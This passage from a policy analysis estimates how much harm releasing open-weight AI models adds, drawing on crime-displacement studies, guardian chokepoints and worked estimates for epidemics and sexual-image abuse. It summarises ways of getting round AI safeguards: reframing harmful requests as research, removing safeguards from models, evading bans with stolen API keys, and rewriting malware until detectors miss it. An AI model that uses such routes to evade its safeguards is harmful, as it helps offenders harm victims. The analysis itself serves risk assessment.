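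In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and announced three arrests, which immediately took seven services offline. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured the effect with a network of decoy computers that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. After adjusting for seasonality and the existing trend, they estimated that attacks worldwide were 32% lower for ten weeks (95% confidence interval 27% to 37%). An independent study of the same operation, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), also found only a temporary reduction.

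Closing a marketplace had a slightly longer effect. In October 2016, the forum HackForums removed the section where booters advertised, and attacks were 30% lower for 13 weeks. Customers could no longer look for a service in the usual place.

Some of the apparent drop in attacks after the FBI operation may have been attackers changing methods. Booters publish running totals of their own attacks, and these began growing again in March 2019 while the decoys still recorded a flat trend. Collier and colleagues think that attackers had moved to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic directly to the target, where the decoys can't detect it. A researcher relying only on the decoys would have overestimated how much crime the operation prevented.

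Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks, so some customers had presumably found other suppliers or methods. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed.

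These figures allow a rough estimate of how many attacks moved. If the blocked services carried a share b of all attacks, and the total fell by a share d, then

Share of blocked attacks that moved = 1 − d/b

Two booters that together accounted for over half of self-reported attacks survived both rounds of seizures, so the seized ones probably carried out less than half. If they carried out 40%, the fall in the self-reported total from about 55 million attacks a week to 45 million, or 18%, implies that 55% of the blocked attacks moved to other booters almost at once. The initial share was probably higher, because attacks often decline around Christmas and some of the fall may have been seasonal. Six weeks later, the total was back to its old level, which implies that close to 100% of the blocked attacks had moved.

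The substitution share rises with time, so a single measurement can overstate or understate it. A 32% drop in attacks that lasts ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as would otherwise occur worldwide in three weeks. That is worthwhile for the people spared, but it is only about 6% of a year's attacks.

About three quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried only one of them, so many visitors may not have known of an alternative. When PayPal closed the accounts of booters, only 11% of the PayPal customers of a large booter called vDOS switched to paying it in bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. A minor inconvenience can therefore make many customers stop using a particular criminal service, though the other 89% may have gone to a competitor rather than given up.

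Police also had some success at reducing demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but growth resumed soon after they ended. During the 2022 operation, the agency also ran fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Forum members began to warn each other that such sites might be traps, a suspicion that makes a substitute less attractive even at the same price.

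### Dark-web markets

Users of illegal online markets have even more reason to move, because they have goods to sell or a drug supply to maintain. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) used bitcoin payment records to study 24 unexpected closures. Some markets closed because of police raids and others because their administrators ran off with the money. Five days after a closure, the number of returning users trading on another market was 85% of the number expected without the closure. Total trade across the markets recovered in nine days on average.

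The people who moved had traded far more than the people who stopped, with a median of about $3,900 compared with about $390. If 85 of every 100 users move and each trades ten times as much as each of the other 15, the movers account for 98% of the trade. (This treats the medians as averages, so it is only an illustration.) Estimating the substitution share by counting users would then make the closures look several times more effective than they were.

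About two thirds of the people who moved went to the same market, usually the biggest one left, because buyers and sellers each want to be where the other is. An AI model's usefulness to one person doesn't depend on how many others use it, so misusers denied one model could scatter across many others. That would make their movement harder to see, but not necessarily less common.

In 2017, Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa, expecting users to move there when its larger competitor, AlphaBay, was closed. Police then closed AlphaBay, and many of its users did move to Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) found in *Lost in the Dream* that after police shut Hansa too, few sellers simply moved to another market as they had after AlphaBay closed. Many started again under new identities. They could still trade, but their new accounts were a worse substitute because they lacked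 the reputations the sellers had built up.

Criminal software services have also recovered from disruption, but with lasting setbacks. Uren reports that Bumblebee, a program for installing other malware, reappeared within five months of a police operation in May 2024. Other services returned within three to six months. Their customers had to spend time rebuilding their attacks around different tools, and sellers became more careful about whom they dealt with.

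### Terrorists who change method

Terrorists are often more committed than someone who pays $10 to disrupt a game, and several kinds of attack may serve their purpose. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors, while other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Counting hijackings alone would therefore exaggerate how much terrorism the detectors prevented.

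The same could happen if a developer withholds a model that helps with biological weapons. Some of the people it would have helped might use a bomb instead. These people would not count towards the substitution share, because a bomb is not an equivalent way to start an epidemic. But the deaths they cause would still reduce the benefit of withholding the model. If an attempt with the model would have killed 100 people on average and the bomb kills five, withholding the model prevents 95 deaths per attempt instead of 100.

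### Why software may be different

Burglary often doesn't move far, partly because a burglar in a new neighbourhood has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away. Open-weight models, by contrast, are free to copy, and one from another continent downloads as easily as one made nearby. Anyone who has heard of one model can find others with a quick search. The substitution share is therefore probably higher for these models than in most studies of ordinary crime.

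People denied the model would still face some of the burglar's difficulties. They would have to know that an alternative exists, get it working and learn how to get good results from it. Such difficulties kept most forum members on commercial chatbots. For a model, the relevant distance is how much the alternative differs from what someone uses now in the skill, hardware and habits it requires.

Withholding a new model also differs from shutting down a service that people already use. When police seize a booter, its customers notice and start looking for a replacement. When a developer decides against a release, would-be misusers keep the tools they already have, and most won't know what they are missing, so fewer of them may look for an equivalent. But they also experience none of the disruption that followed the police operations, so the temporary drops in attacks are a poor guide to the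 benefit of withholding a model. The studies are more useful for showing which offenders look for substitutes and how quickly they find them.

### Estimating the share from the alternatives

No one has measured what share of would-be misusers would turn to something else if a model's weights were withheld, so an analyst has to estimate it from the alternatives those people have.

| Alternative | Capability | Cost | Risk of detection |
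|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Usually the best, but they refuse some requests and their makers restrict some models | A subscription, plus time spent rewording requests | The company can keep logs and ban accounts |
| Existing open-weight models | Usually some months behind the best closed models | A free download, plus a computer or rented server | The developer sees nothing, though a hosting company might |
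| Criminal services | Anything from a relabelled chatbot to a working attack | Often a few dollars a month, with a risk of being cheated | Police may seize the customer list or run the service |
| Tools without AI | Good for established methods, poor where the work needs adapting | Often free, but they take more time and skill | Varies with the crime |

An alternative counts only if it is good enough for the particular crime, the person can get it and use it, and the person would accept the risk. For example, a closed model may be capable enough to help with a bomb plot, but a plotter who fears being caught through its logs may not use it.

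Closed models are the hardest to assess, because the assessment depends on how often they help people who mean harm. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the answers gave more help than a web search would. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway.

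The models complied 17% of the time when the testers said they wanted to cause harm, and 42% of the time when they presented the same technical request as research. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. A terrorist who wants help with logistics therefore probably has more substitutes than one who wants to make a bomb.

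None of these percentages is the substitution share. Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the averages mostly describe open-weight models. Two of the open models had their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The testers also asked each question only once, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, whereas a real misuser can keep trying and needs only one model that answers. If four closed models each had an independent 30% chance of answering a request, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would answer. Models may refuse the same requests, which would lower that chance.

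An answer can also be useful without being equivalent to the withheld model's. The benchmark compared answers with a web search, which is the right test of whether a model adds anything to public information. To estimate the substitution share, evaluators would need to compare the answers with those of the model being considered for release. They should also test whole tasks, because a plotter who gets seven answers out of ten may still be unable to finish.

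Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which somebody used AI as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools. That variety suggests few of the plotters depended on one particular product. But the count includes only people who found a tool they could use, so we can't tell from it how many others looked for one and failed.

Some would-be misusers could use more than one alternative, so adding up the number each would serve counts those people more than once. Suppose closed models would be an adequate substitute for 40% of would-be misusers, existing open models for 50% and criminal services for 20%, which adds up to 110%. If everyone who could use a closed model or a criminal service could also use an open model, the substitution share is 50%. If the three are independent, it is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 76%. With as little overlap as possible, it is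 100%. Asking the same people about all the alternatives, or testing the same tasks on all of them, would narrow this range.

Different crimes also need separate estimates. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a new hacking model. Of these, 900 carry out routine break-ins, and 95% of them could get equivalent help from existing tools. The other 100 want to find and exploit unknown flaws, and only 10% of them could get equivalent help. By headcount, the substitution share is 86.5%. If each of the 100 would do 20 times as much harm as each of the 900, the share weighted by harm is 36%. Weighting by harm lowers the share here because the most harmful users would have trouble finding a replacement, whereas weighting by trade raised it in the dark-web markets because the most active users were the ones who moved.

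Uren may therefore be right about everyday hacking but wrong about a model well ahead of its rivals. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, people who only wanted to automate familiar attacks already had plenty of other models to use, but those who wanted to build new browser exploits had no other open model as good and no access to Mythos Preview.

### How long the alternatives stay worse

People who can't find an equivalent model on the day of the decision may have one six months later. The formula for added harm accounts for this delay separately, as T. Open models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones, so T is often short. This limits how long withholding can help, but it can still have an effect during that time.

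Suppose a certain kind of help leads to 1,000 extra crimes a year, 40% of would-be misusers could already get it elsewhere, and an equivalent open model will appear in six months. The release then adds 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 300 crimes. The estimate falls to zero if an analyst raises the 40% to 100% because "everyone will have it soon", and rises to 600 if the analyst ignores the coming model and counts a full year.

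The formula treats the substitution share as constant until the equivalent model arrives. The booter studies suggest that the share rises as people learn about alternatives and suppliers adapt. If it rose steadily from 40% to 100% over the six months, the average share without a substitute would be 30% instead of 60%, and the release would add 150 crimes instead of 300. The analyst can account for the change by estimating each month separately and adding the results.

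A delay matters most if it prevents a crime altogether. A fraudster who has to wait six months for a better model may commit the extra frauds later, but the people who would have been victims during those six months are still spared. A would-be attacker in a brief personal crisis may no longer want to hurt anyone by the time the model appears.

### Two kinds of movement

If people denied the new model would commit the same crimes with another one, the release adds less harm. If the release instead leads people to switch from one crime to another, its effect on total harm depends on which crime does more damage.

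Suppose a release leads 300 people to start committing online fraud, and each costs victims $20,000 a year, or $6 million in total. If 100 of them give up burglary that had cost victims $50,000 a year per burglar, burglary losses fall by $5 million and the net increase in harm is $1 million. If the 100 instead give up shoplifting that had cost shops $2,000 a year per shoplifter, the net increase is $5.8 million. If they continue their old crimes as well, the net increase is the full $6 million.

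Switching methods can also greatly increase expected harm without adding any offenders. Suppose ten people would have carried out knife attacks that killed one person each on average. Conversations with a model lead them to try releasing a pathogen instead, each with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. Expected deaths rise from ten to 1,000, but an estimate that counted only new offenders would miss the increase because the number of attackers is the same.

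To include such changes, the analyst takes the harm people do through the new crimes and subtracts the harm they would have done through the crimes they abandon. The result replaces the difference in brackets in the formula for added harm, and the substitution share and T apply as before. Comparing crimes requires a common measure, such as money or deaths. Governments have published rough estimates of the cost of burglary, robbery and other common crimes, including the distress they cause, but there is no obvious price for a harm such as a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl.

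There is almost no data on offenders who switch crimes because of AI. Researchers can tell from downloads and forum posts that a new model has become popular with criminals, but not what those people used or did before. A thousand hackers who adopt it might all have switched from an older model that worked just as well, in which case the release added nothing, or they might be former spammers who can now break into companies. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same offenders before and after a release, for instance through forum accounts or interviews with people the police have caught.

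## Who can still prevent harm after release, and which targets become easier to attack

An offender with a model, whether the new one or a substitute, still has to get past everyone else who could stop the crime. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer stop it by refusing requests or banning the user. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that publishing the weights also defeats rate limits and hidden watermarks in the model's output.

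### What a developer's monitoring is worth

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This total overstates the number of criminals, because the company also bans people for breaking its terms of service, using Claude from unsupported countries and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), being under 18. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. Stricter enforcement or a wave of automated sign-ups seems a more likely cause of this nearly eightfold increase than a similar increase in the number of criminals.

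Appeals don't show how many bans were mistakes. Users won 42,000 of their 398,000 appeals, or 11%, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. The users who didn't appeal could include both fraudsters with spare accounts and innocent people who didn't bother.

To estimate how many offenders the 11.4 million bans stopped, an analyst would need to know what share of the bans were for serious crime, how many accounts each offender had, and what share of offenders gave up rather than coming back or using something else. Suppose 1% of the bans were for serious crime, each offender had five accounts, and half of the offenders gave up. The bans would then have stopped 11,400 people. If the figures were instead 0.1%, 20 accounts and one in ten giving up, the bans would have stopped 57. These inputs are invented, but both sets are consistent with the number of bans.

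Some banned users come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after the company had disrupted it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys. Blocking a stolen key cuts off its rightful owner, and the thief switches to another key. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity, which makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name but doesn't solve the problem of stolen keys.

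Refusals can fail in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider programme also ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers, where no developer could refuse requests or monitor use.

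The best evidence that monitoring is valuable comes from the most capable models. In the hacking cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used its weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. If the weights had been public, the criminal could have downloaded them. Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but these failed attempts are still a clear case of a guardian keeping a determined offender away from a better tool.

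Monitoring also gives developers evidence about offenders, which they lose if they release the weights. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse. Between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, the share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. They chose accounts with detailed records, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

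### The guardians that remain

| Guardian | When it can stop the crime | Common way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | When someone tries to download the model | Another site or a stored copy |
| Cloud provider | When someone rents computers to run the model or launch an attack | Stolen accounts or private hardware |
| DNA synthesis company | When someone orders genetic material | A company that doesn't screen orders |
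| Social platform | When an offender tries to reach an audience or a victim | New accounts, or a different platform |
| Bank | When the victim pays | Cryptocurrency, or accounts in false names |
| Software maintainer | Before the attack, by fixing the flaw | Attacking people who haven't installed the fix |
| Police | During planning, or after the crime | Working from a country that won't cooperate |

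Most of these guardians can act without knowing which model the offender used, so an open release doesn't remove them.

After release, a hosting site has the control most like the developer's before release, but it can act only when someone downloads a model and can't monitor the requests that follow. Checking every user would be a huge job, since one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Removing particular uploads is more practical, but when Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, other modified versions stayed on the site.

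The law is of limited help after release. As De Gregorio explains, the European Union's AI Act applies to any model made available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face. It exempts free and open-source models from most duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". It is unclear whether that exemption covers models with public weights but private training data. Either way, a developer can't carry out a duty to monitor or restrict copies it doesn't control.

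Cloud providers matter most for large models, because few people own the hardware to run one. They could check who their customers are and look for signs of abuse, but criminal work can look ordinary. According to Anthropic, a suspected affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that programmers had left in the code. A security researcher might do the same for good reasons.

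Identity checks are also hard to impose at short notice. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are public if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. In June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A cloud provider could face the same problem if it were told to block certain people from using an open-weight model.

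Social platforms have a better record, at least against influence campaigns. The Chinese user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days, and OpenAI found no YouTube video from the campaign with more than four views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two further campaigns that attracted little or no attention, and X appears to have suspended some of the accounts without OpenAI's help. Enforcement may not fully explain the lack of attention, since many of these accounts had hardly any followers and a model can't easily supply an audience. In another operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some of the accounts posting them were more popular.

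However, scammers can pay to reach victims. A Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI disrupted found its victims through social media adverts. It then asked them for increasingly large payments by bank transfer or digital wallet, so banks had several chances to intervene. The scammers' messages suggest they still took thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI couldn't verify this. Criminals are also attacking financial companies' identity checks. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model had bots that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got through automated identity checks and saved the accounts for later.

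Guardians can also help each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. If the scammers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, WhatsApp could still have closed their accounts, but no AI company could have searched their prompts for other victims.

Police seem to make little direct use of developers' records. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two government requests for the content of users' conversations, 20 for other data and no emergency requests. Companies also report some crimes without being asked. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, about 84% of which concerned files that matched known abuse images. When someone makes abuse images privately with an open-weight model,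 no developer sends a report, so police have to find the offender some other way, such as when the images circulate.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus needs physical material that no model can supply. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention and finds none as promising. A DNA order shows who the customer is and what they want to make, and only about 200 companies worldwide produce DNA long enough to be a gene.

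Many DNA synthesis companies already screen their orders voluntarily. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, cites experts' estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. An attacker's chance of avoiding screening may be higher than 20%, because they can choose a company that doesn't screen. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

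Partial screening helps more when a refusal has consequences for the attacker. Suppose 80% of companies screen perfectly and an attacker picks companies at random. If a refusal has no consequences, an attacker who tries five companies has a 67% chance of finding one that doesn't screen. If the first refusal leads to a police visit that ends the attempt, the chance is 20%. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen will succeed either way.

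IFP reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50% to 60%. IFP proposes a target of 80% and wants attackers to be unsure which companies screen. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The comparison somewhat overstates how well screening would deter attackers, because a professional car thief runs that risk with every car, whereas someone trying to start a pandemic may need only one successful set of orders.

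Screening software seems to work reasonably well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently updated tools on short pieces of DNA encoding dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look unfamiliar. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and upgrades improved the other two. For now, companies that screen badly or not at all are a larger weakness than the software.

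An American policy issued on 5 November 2026 closes part of that gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers and report flagged orders. Desktop DNA printers will have to block any job that an approved screening tool hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover private buyers, and a lone attacker is likely to be one. Some suppliers may screen everybody anyway, and bills in Congress could require them to. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing rules to encourage screening abroad too, since foreign suppliers want access to the market.

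### Victims who were not worth attacking before

AI also changes which targets are suitable, mainly by making each attack cheaper. An attack pays if the chance of success multiplied by the takings is greater than the cost of the attempt, so

Break-even takings = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

The following numbers are invented.

| | By hand | With cheap automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $200 | $2 |
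| Chance of success | 2% | 1% |
| Break-even takings from a successful attack | $10,000 | $200 |
| Expected profit from attacking a firm that would yield $1,000 | −$180 | +$8 |

The automated attack is half as likely to work, but it makes every firm that would yield between $200 and $10,000 profitable to attack. An attacker who used it on 200,000 firms that would each yield $1,000 could expect 2,000 successes and a profit of $1.6 million. Attacking the same firms by hand would lose $36 million.

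Some of an attacker's work is harder to automate. If each successful attack also took $300 worth of human labor to negotiate with the victim and move the money, it would have to bring in $500 rather than $200 to break even. A bank that makes stolen money harder to move can therefore protect victims with little to steal, even if it never blocks their payments.

Real attackers already work on this scale. Anthropic describes one who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating a method that had worked once, with small changes for each target. Unusual systems used to have some protection because learning how they worked wasn't worth an attacker's time. Anthropic thinks this protection is gone, because a model can figure out how an unfamiliar system works for an attacker who doesn't understand it.

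People who are slow to install updates also become easier targets. When a maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Suppose a company installs fixes after 20 days. If attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, the company is safe from that flaw. If a model lets them build it in one day, the same company is exposed for 19 days. Attackers can also find flaws that have no fix yet. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated search turned up more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month.

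The attackers in these cases used Claude, in some cases with stolen keys whose owners paid for the usage. Cheap automation therefore doesn't depend on open weights. An open release makes the most difference to offenders who can't get or keep access to a hosted model, or whose requests such a model would refuse.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Supporters of open release argue that it equips defenders as well. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains free software, can use an open-weight model to look for flaws without asking permission or sending private code to an outside company. Nobody can withdraw weights that a defender has already downloaded, whereas hosted access can disappear, as it did in June 2026, when defenders lost access to Anthropic's two models along with everyone else.

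There is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but much of it comes from closed models. For example, trusted organisations found flaws with Mythos Preview. Guru and colleagues describe a programme that lets vetted defenders keep using Anthropic's models for work that could also serve an attack. Such schemes give defenders a better tool while keeping it from most attackers. An open release reaches more defenders, including those no company would have vetted, but it reaches attackers on the same day. Outside computer security, IFP cites a study in which AI cut the cost of checking a DNA company's customer from $14.04 to $1.18 with no loss of accuracy. If guardians often skip checks because of the cost, such savings could matter more than better detection.

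Critics reply that defenders are slower. An attacker can use a new flaw as soon as the attack works, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. De Gregorio adds that attackers can design malware to fool AI detectors, and that false alarms can overwhelm the people who respond to them. One espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detection methods faster than defenders can introduce them.

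Both sides may be right over different periods. Once everyone has installed a fix, that flaw is gone, so a model that helps both attackers and defenders find flaws could eventually leave software safer. The harm comes before then and falls mostly on people who update late. A developer could reduce it by giving software maintainers the model some weeks before publishing the weights. Early access would do little for equipment that nobody updates, and nothing for crimes without an equivalent defence, such as making fake nudes, since having an image generator doesn't protect anyone from them.

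### Guardians in the formula

Guardians that stop an attempt lower p, the chance of success. If q is the chance that an attempt would succeed with nobody in the way, and each guardian stops a share g of the attempts that reach it, then

p = q × (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × …

An open release can raise q, and it sets the developer's g to zero for anyone who runs the weights privately. Guardians that act after a crime succeeds lower h, the harm from each success. For example, a bank may recover half of the stolen money, or a platform may remove a fake image after 100 people have seen it instead of 100,000.

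The same model can therefore add very different amounts of harm in different fields. Suppose it raises q from 10% to 30% for two crimes, each with 1,000 attempts a year. If the remaining guardians stop 95% of attempts at one crime, p rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the model adds 10 successes. If they stop only 10% of attempts at the other, p rises from 9% to 27%, and the model adds 180. Influence campaigns that depend on large platforms may be closer to the first case, and sexual images shared in private chats closer to the second.

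Multiplying the shares assumes that each guardian's chance of stopping an attempt is the same whether or not the others have failed. But a false identity that fools one company may well fool the next, so several identity checks can stop few more attempts than one.

The model may also weaken the guardians. If it reduces the share of attempts stopped in the first case from 95% to 90%, p rises to 3% and the model adds 25 successes instead of 10. This could realistically happen with malware detectors, because attackers can test against them until their malware gets through. It is less likely with a bank that delays every large transfer by a day, because the delay applies however convincing the scammer's messages are.

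## Two worked estimates and their use in a release decision

The two examples below apply the formula for added harm to a very rare crime and a common one. Many of the inputs are invented, so neither example is a forecast.

### A rare crime: starting an epidemic

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model as good at helping people make viruses as the AI in Righetti's main scenario. AI that capable would raise expected deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The developer still has to work out how much of that increase to attribute to this release.

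| Step | Value | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added deaths a year from help of this kind | 14,000 − 2,000 | Righetti | 12,000 a year |
| Would-be attackers with no equivalent help elsewhere (1 − s) | 25% | Invented | 3,000 a year |
| Years until an equivalent model appears (T) | 0.5 | Assumed | 1,500 in total |

The half year for T is a rough guess based on the usual lag of open models. The four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking would give 1,000 to 1,750 deaths, but the lag may be different in biology.

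Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would increase by 0.9 percentage points. Applying the same steps to this figure gives a chance of about one in 900 that the release leads to an epidemic. So the release would almost certainly not lead to an epidemic, whether or not it was a mistake.

Multiplying one in 900 by Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 2,800 deaths, nearly twice the 1,500 in the table. The two results differ because Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, which are lower than the averages here, so 1,500 is probably too low.

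The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges for substitution and time are invented, and the others come from Righetti.

| Input | Range | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, in all three groups together | A tenth to ten times the central values | 150 to 15,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1 million to 10 million | 60 to 6,000 |
| People able to carry out an attack | 206,000 to 4.87 million | About 300 to 7,400 |
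| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 750 to 3,000 |
| Substitution share | 90% to 50% | 600 to 3,000 |
| Time until an equivalent model | 3 to 12 months | 750 to 3,000 |

Intent has the largest effect on the estimate. The range for deaths per epidemic is proportionally as wide, but part of it probably reflects differences between epidemics, which matter less for an average. If the low, central and high values for intent were equally likely, the average would be 5,550 deaths, almost four times the central estimate.

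Even the central estimate of 1,500 deaths is in doubt. Using the much lower figure from Righetti's appendix for everyone except the biology PhDs would reduce it to about 220, and using the medians from Righetti's reviewers would reduce it to 750.

Several inputs can also be wrong at once. Righetti's 90% intervals are 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the AI help and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If we pair the two low ends and the two high ends, the release adds between about 130 and 34,000 deaths, even if the substitution share and the delay are exactly right. A year spent studying substitutes could therefore leave nearly all of this uncertainty in place.

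### A common crime: making sexual images of real people

Now suppose a developer is about to publish an image model that will have ten million users. The numbers in this example are all invented, including T, which is 1 because we assume no equivalent model will appear for a year.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want to make abusive sexual images of someone | 1% of 10 million | 100,000 |
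| Those who act in a year if they have only weaker tools | 5% | 5,000 |
| Those who act in a year with a model like this one | 8% | 8,000 |
| Additional offenders | 8,000 − 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Additional offenders with no equivalent elsewhere | 40% (s = 60%) | 1,200 |
| Victims | 3 per offender | 3,600 a year |

The 5% has to apply to a world with only weaker tools. If the developer measured it from what people do today, it would already reflect the availability of substitutes, and the release would add 9,000 victims.

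The calculation also leaves out existing offenders who do more harm with a better tool. If the 5,000 people who would have acted anyway each had four victims instead of three, and the same 60% could have reached four with another model, the release would add 2,000 victims.

| Input | Range | Added victims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who want to | 0.5% to 2% | 1,800 to 7,200 |
| Share of those who act after the release | 5% to 12% | 0 to 8,400 |
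| Substitution share | 100% to 20% | 0 to 7,200 |
| Victims per offender | 2 to 5 | 2,400 to 6,000 |

These ranges are also invented, but there is a reason to care most about effort and substitution. If the release doesn't make the crime easier, or if everyone could get an equivalent, it adds no victims. Errors in the other two inputs affect the size of the estimate but not whether the release adds any harm.

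The number of people who want to commit the crime is also easier to estimate than in the biological example, because a survey can count people who have acted. Under the inputs above, 0.05% of users offend each year with existing tools. In Umbach and colleagues' survey, 1.8% of people admitted to such abuse at some time. The survey covers more than one year and more than one kind of act, but the gap is wide enough that the invented 0.05% may well be too low. Ten times as many offenders would mean ten times as many added victims. A developer could run a new survey before release to correct the estimate.

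A developer could also measure effort by timing volunteers as they make a harmless picture of a consenting adult, for example in a spacesuit, with existing tools and with the new model. Other volunteers, without access to the new model, could try to match its results with anything else they found. The share who succeeded within an evening would be a first estimate of the substitution share. These volunteers would have less motive than real offenders and nothing to hide, so their persistence would be a poor guide to how long offenders would keep trying. Converting the time saved into a rise from 5% to 8% would still take judgement.

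### Common errors

| Error | How to spot it | Effect on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all users as potential attackers | The number of offenders rises in step with downloads | 8% of all ten million users is 800,000 offenders instead of 8,000 |
| Multiplying linked factors as if they were independent | One average covers everybody | 3,600 victims instead of 6,300, if only 30% of the newcomers would find an equivalent |
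| Counting all misuse as added harm | There is no figure for the world without the release | 24,000 victims instead of 3,600 |
| Assuming full displacement | The answer is zero however capable the model is | No deaths instead of 1,500 |
| Giving an average without its range | Nobody can tell which input would change the answer | 1,500 deaths, with no sign that it could be 150 or 15,000 |

Download counts make the first error tempting because they are precise and easy to find. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Someone who assumed one criminal per 100 downloads would report about 4,100 criminals without evidence of any.

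The error with linked factors is harder to notice. In the image example, a release draws in people who wouldn't act when it took more effort. They are probably less willing to search for a substitute than people who were already offending. A substitution share measured on existing offenders would then be too high for the newcomers, and using it would lower the estimate from 6,300 victims to 3,600.

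### Release zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai provides a rule for deciding whether to release a model, which estimates like these don't include. It sorts models into three zones.

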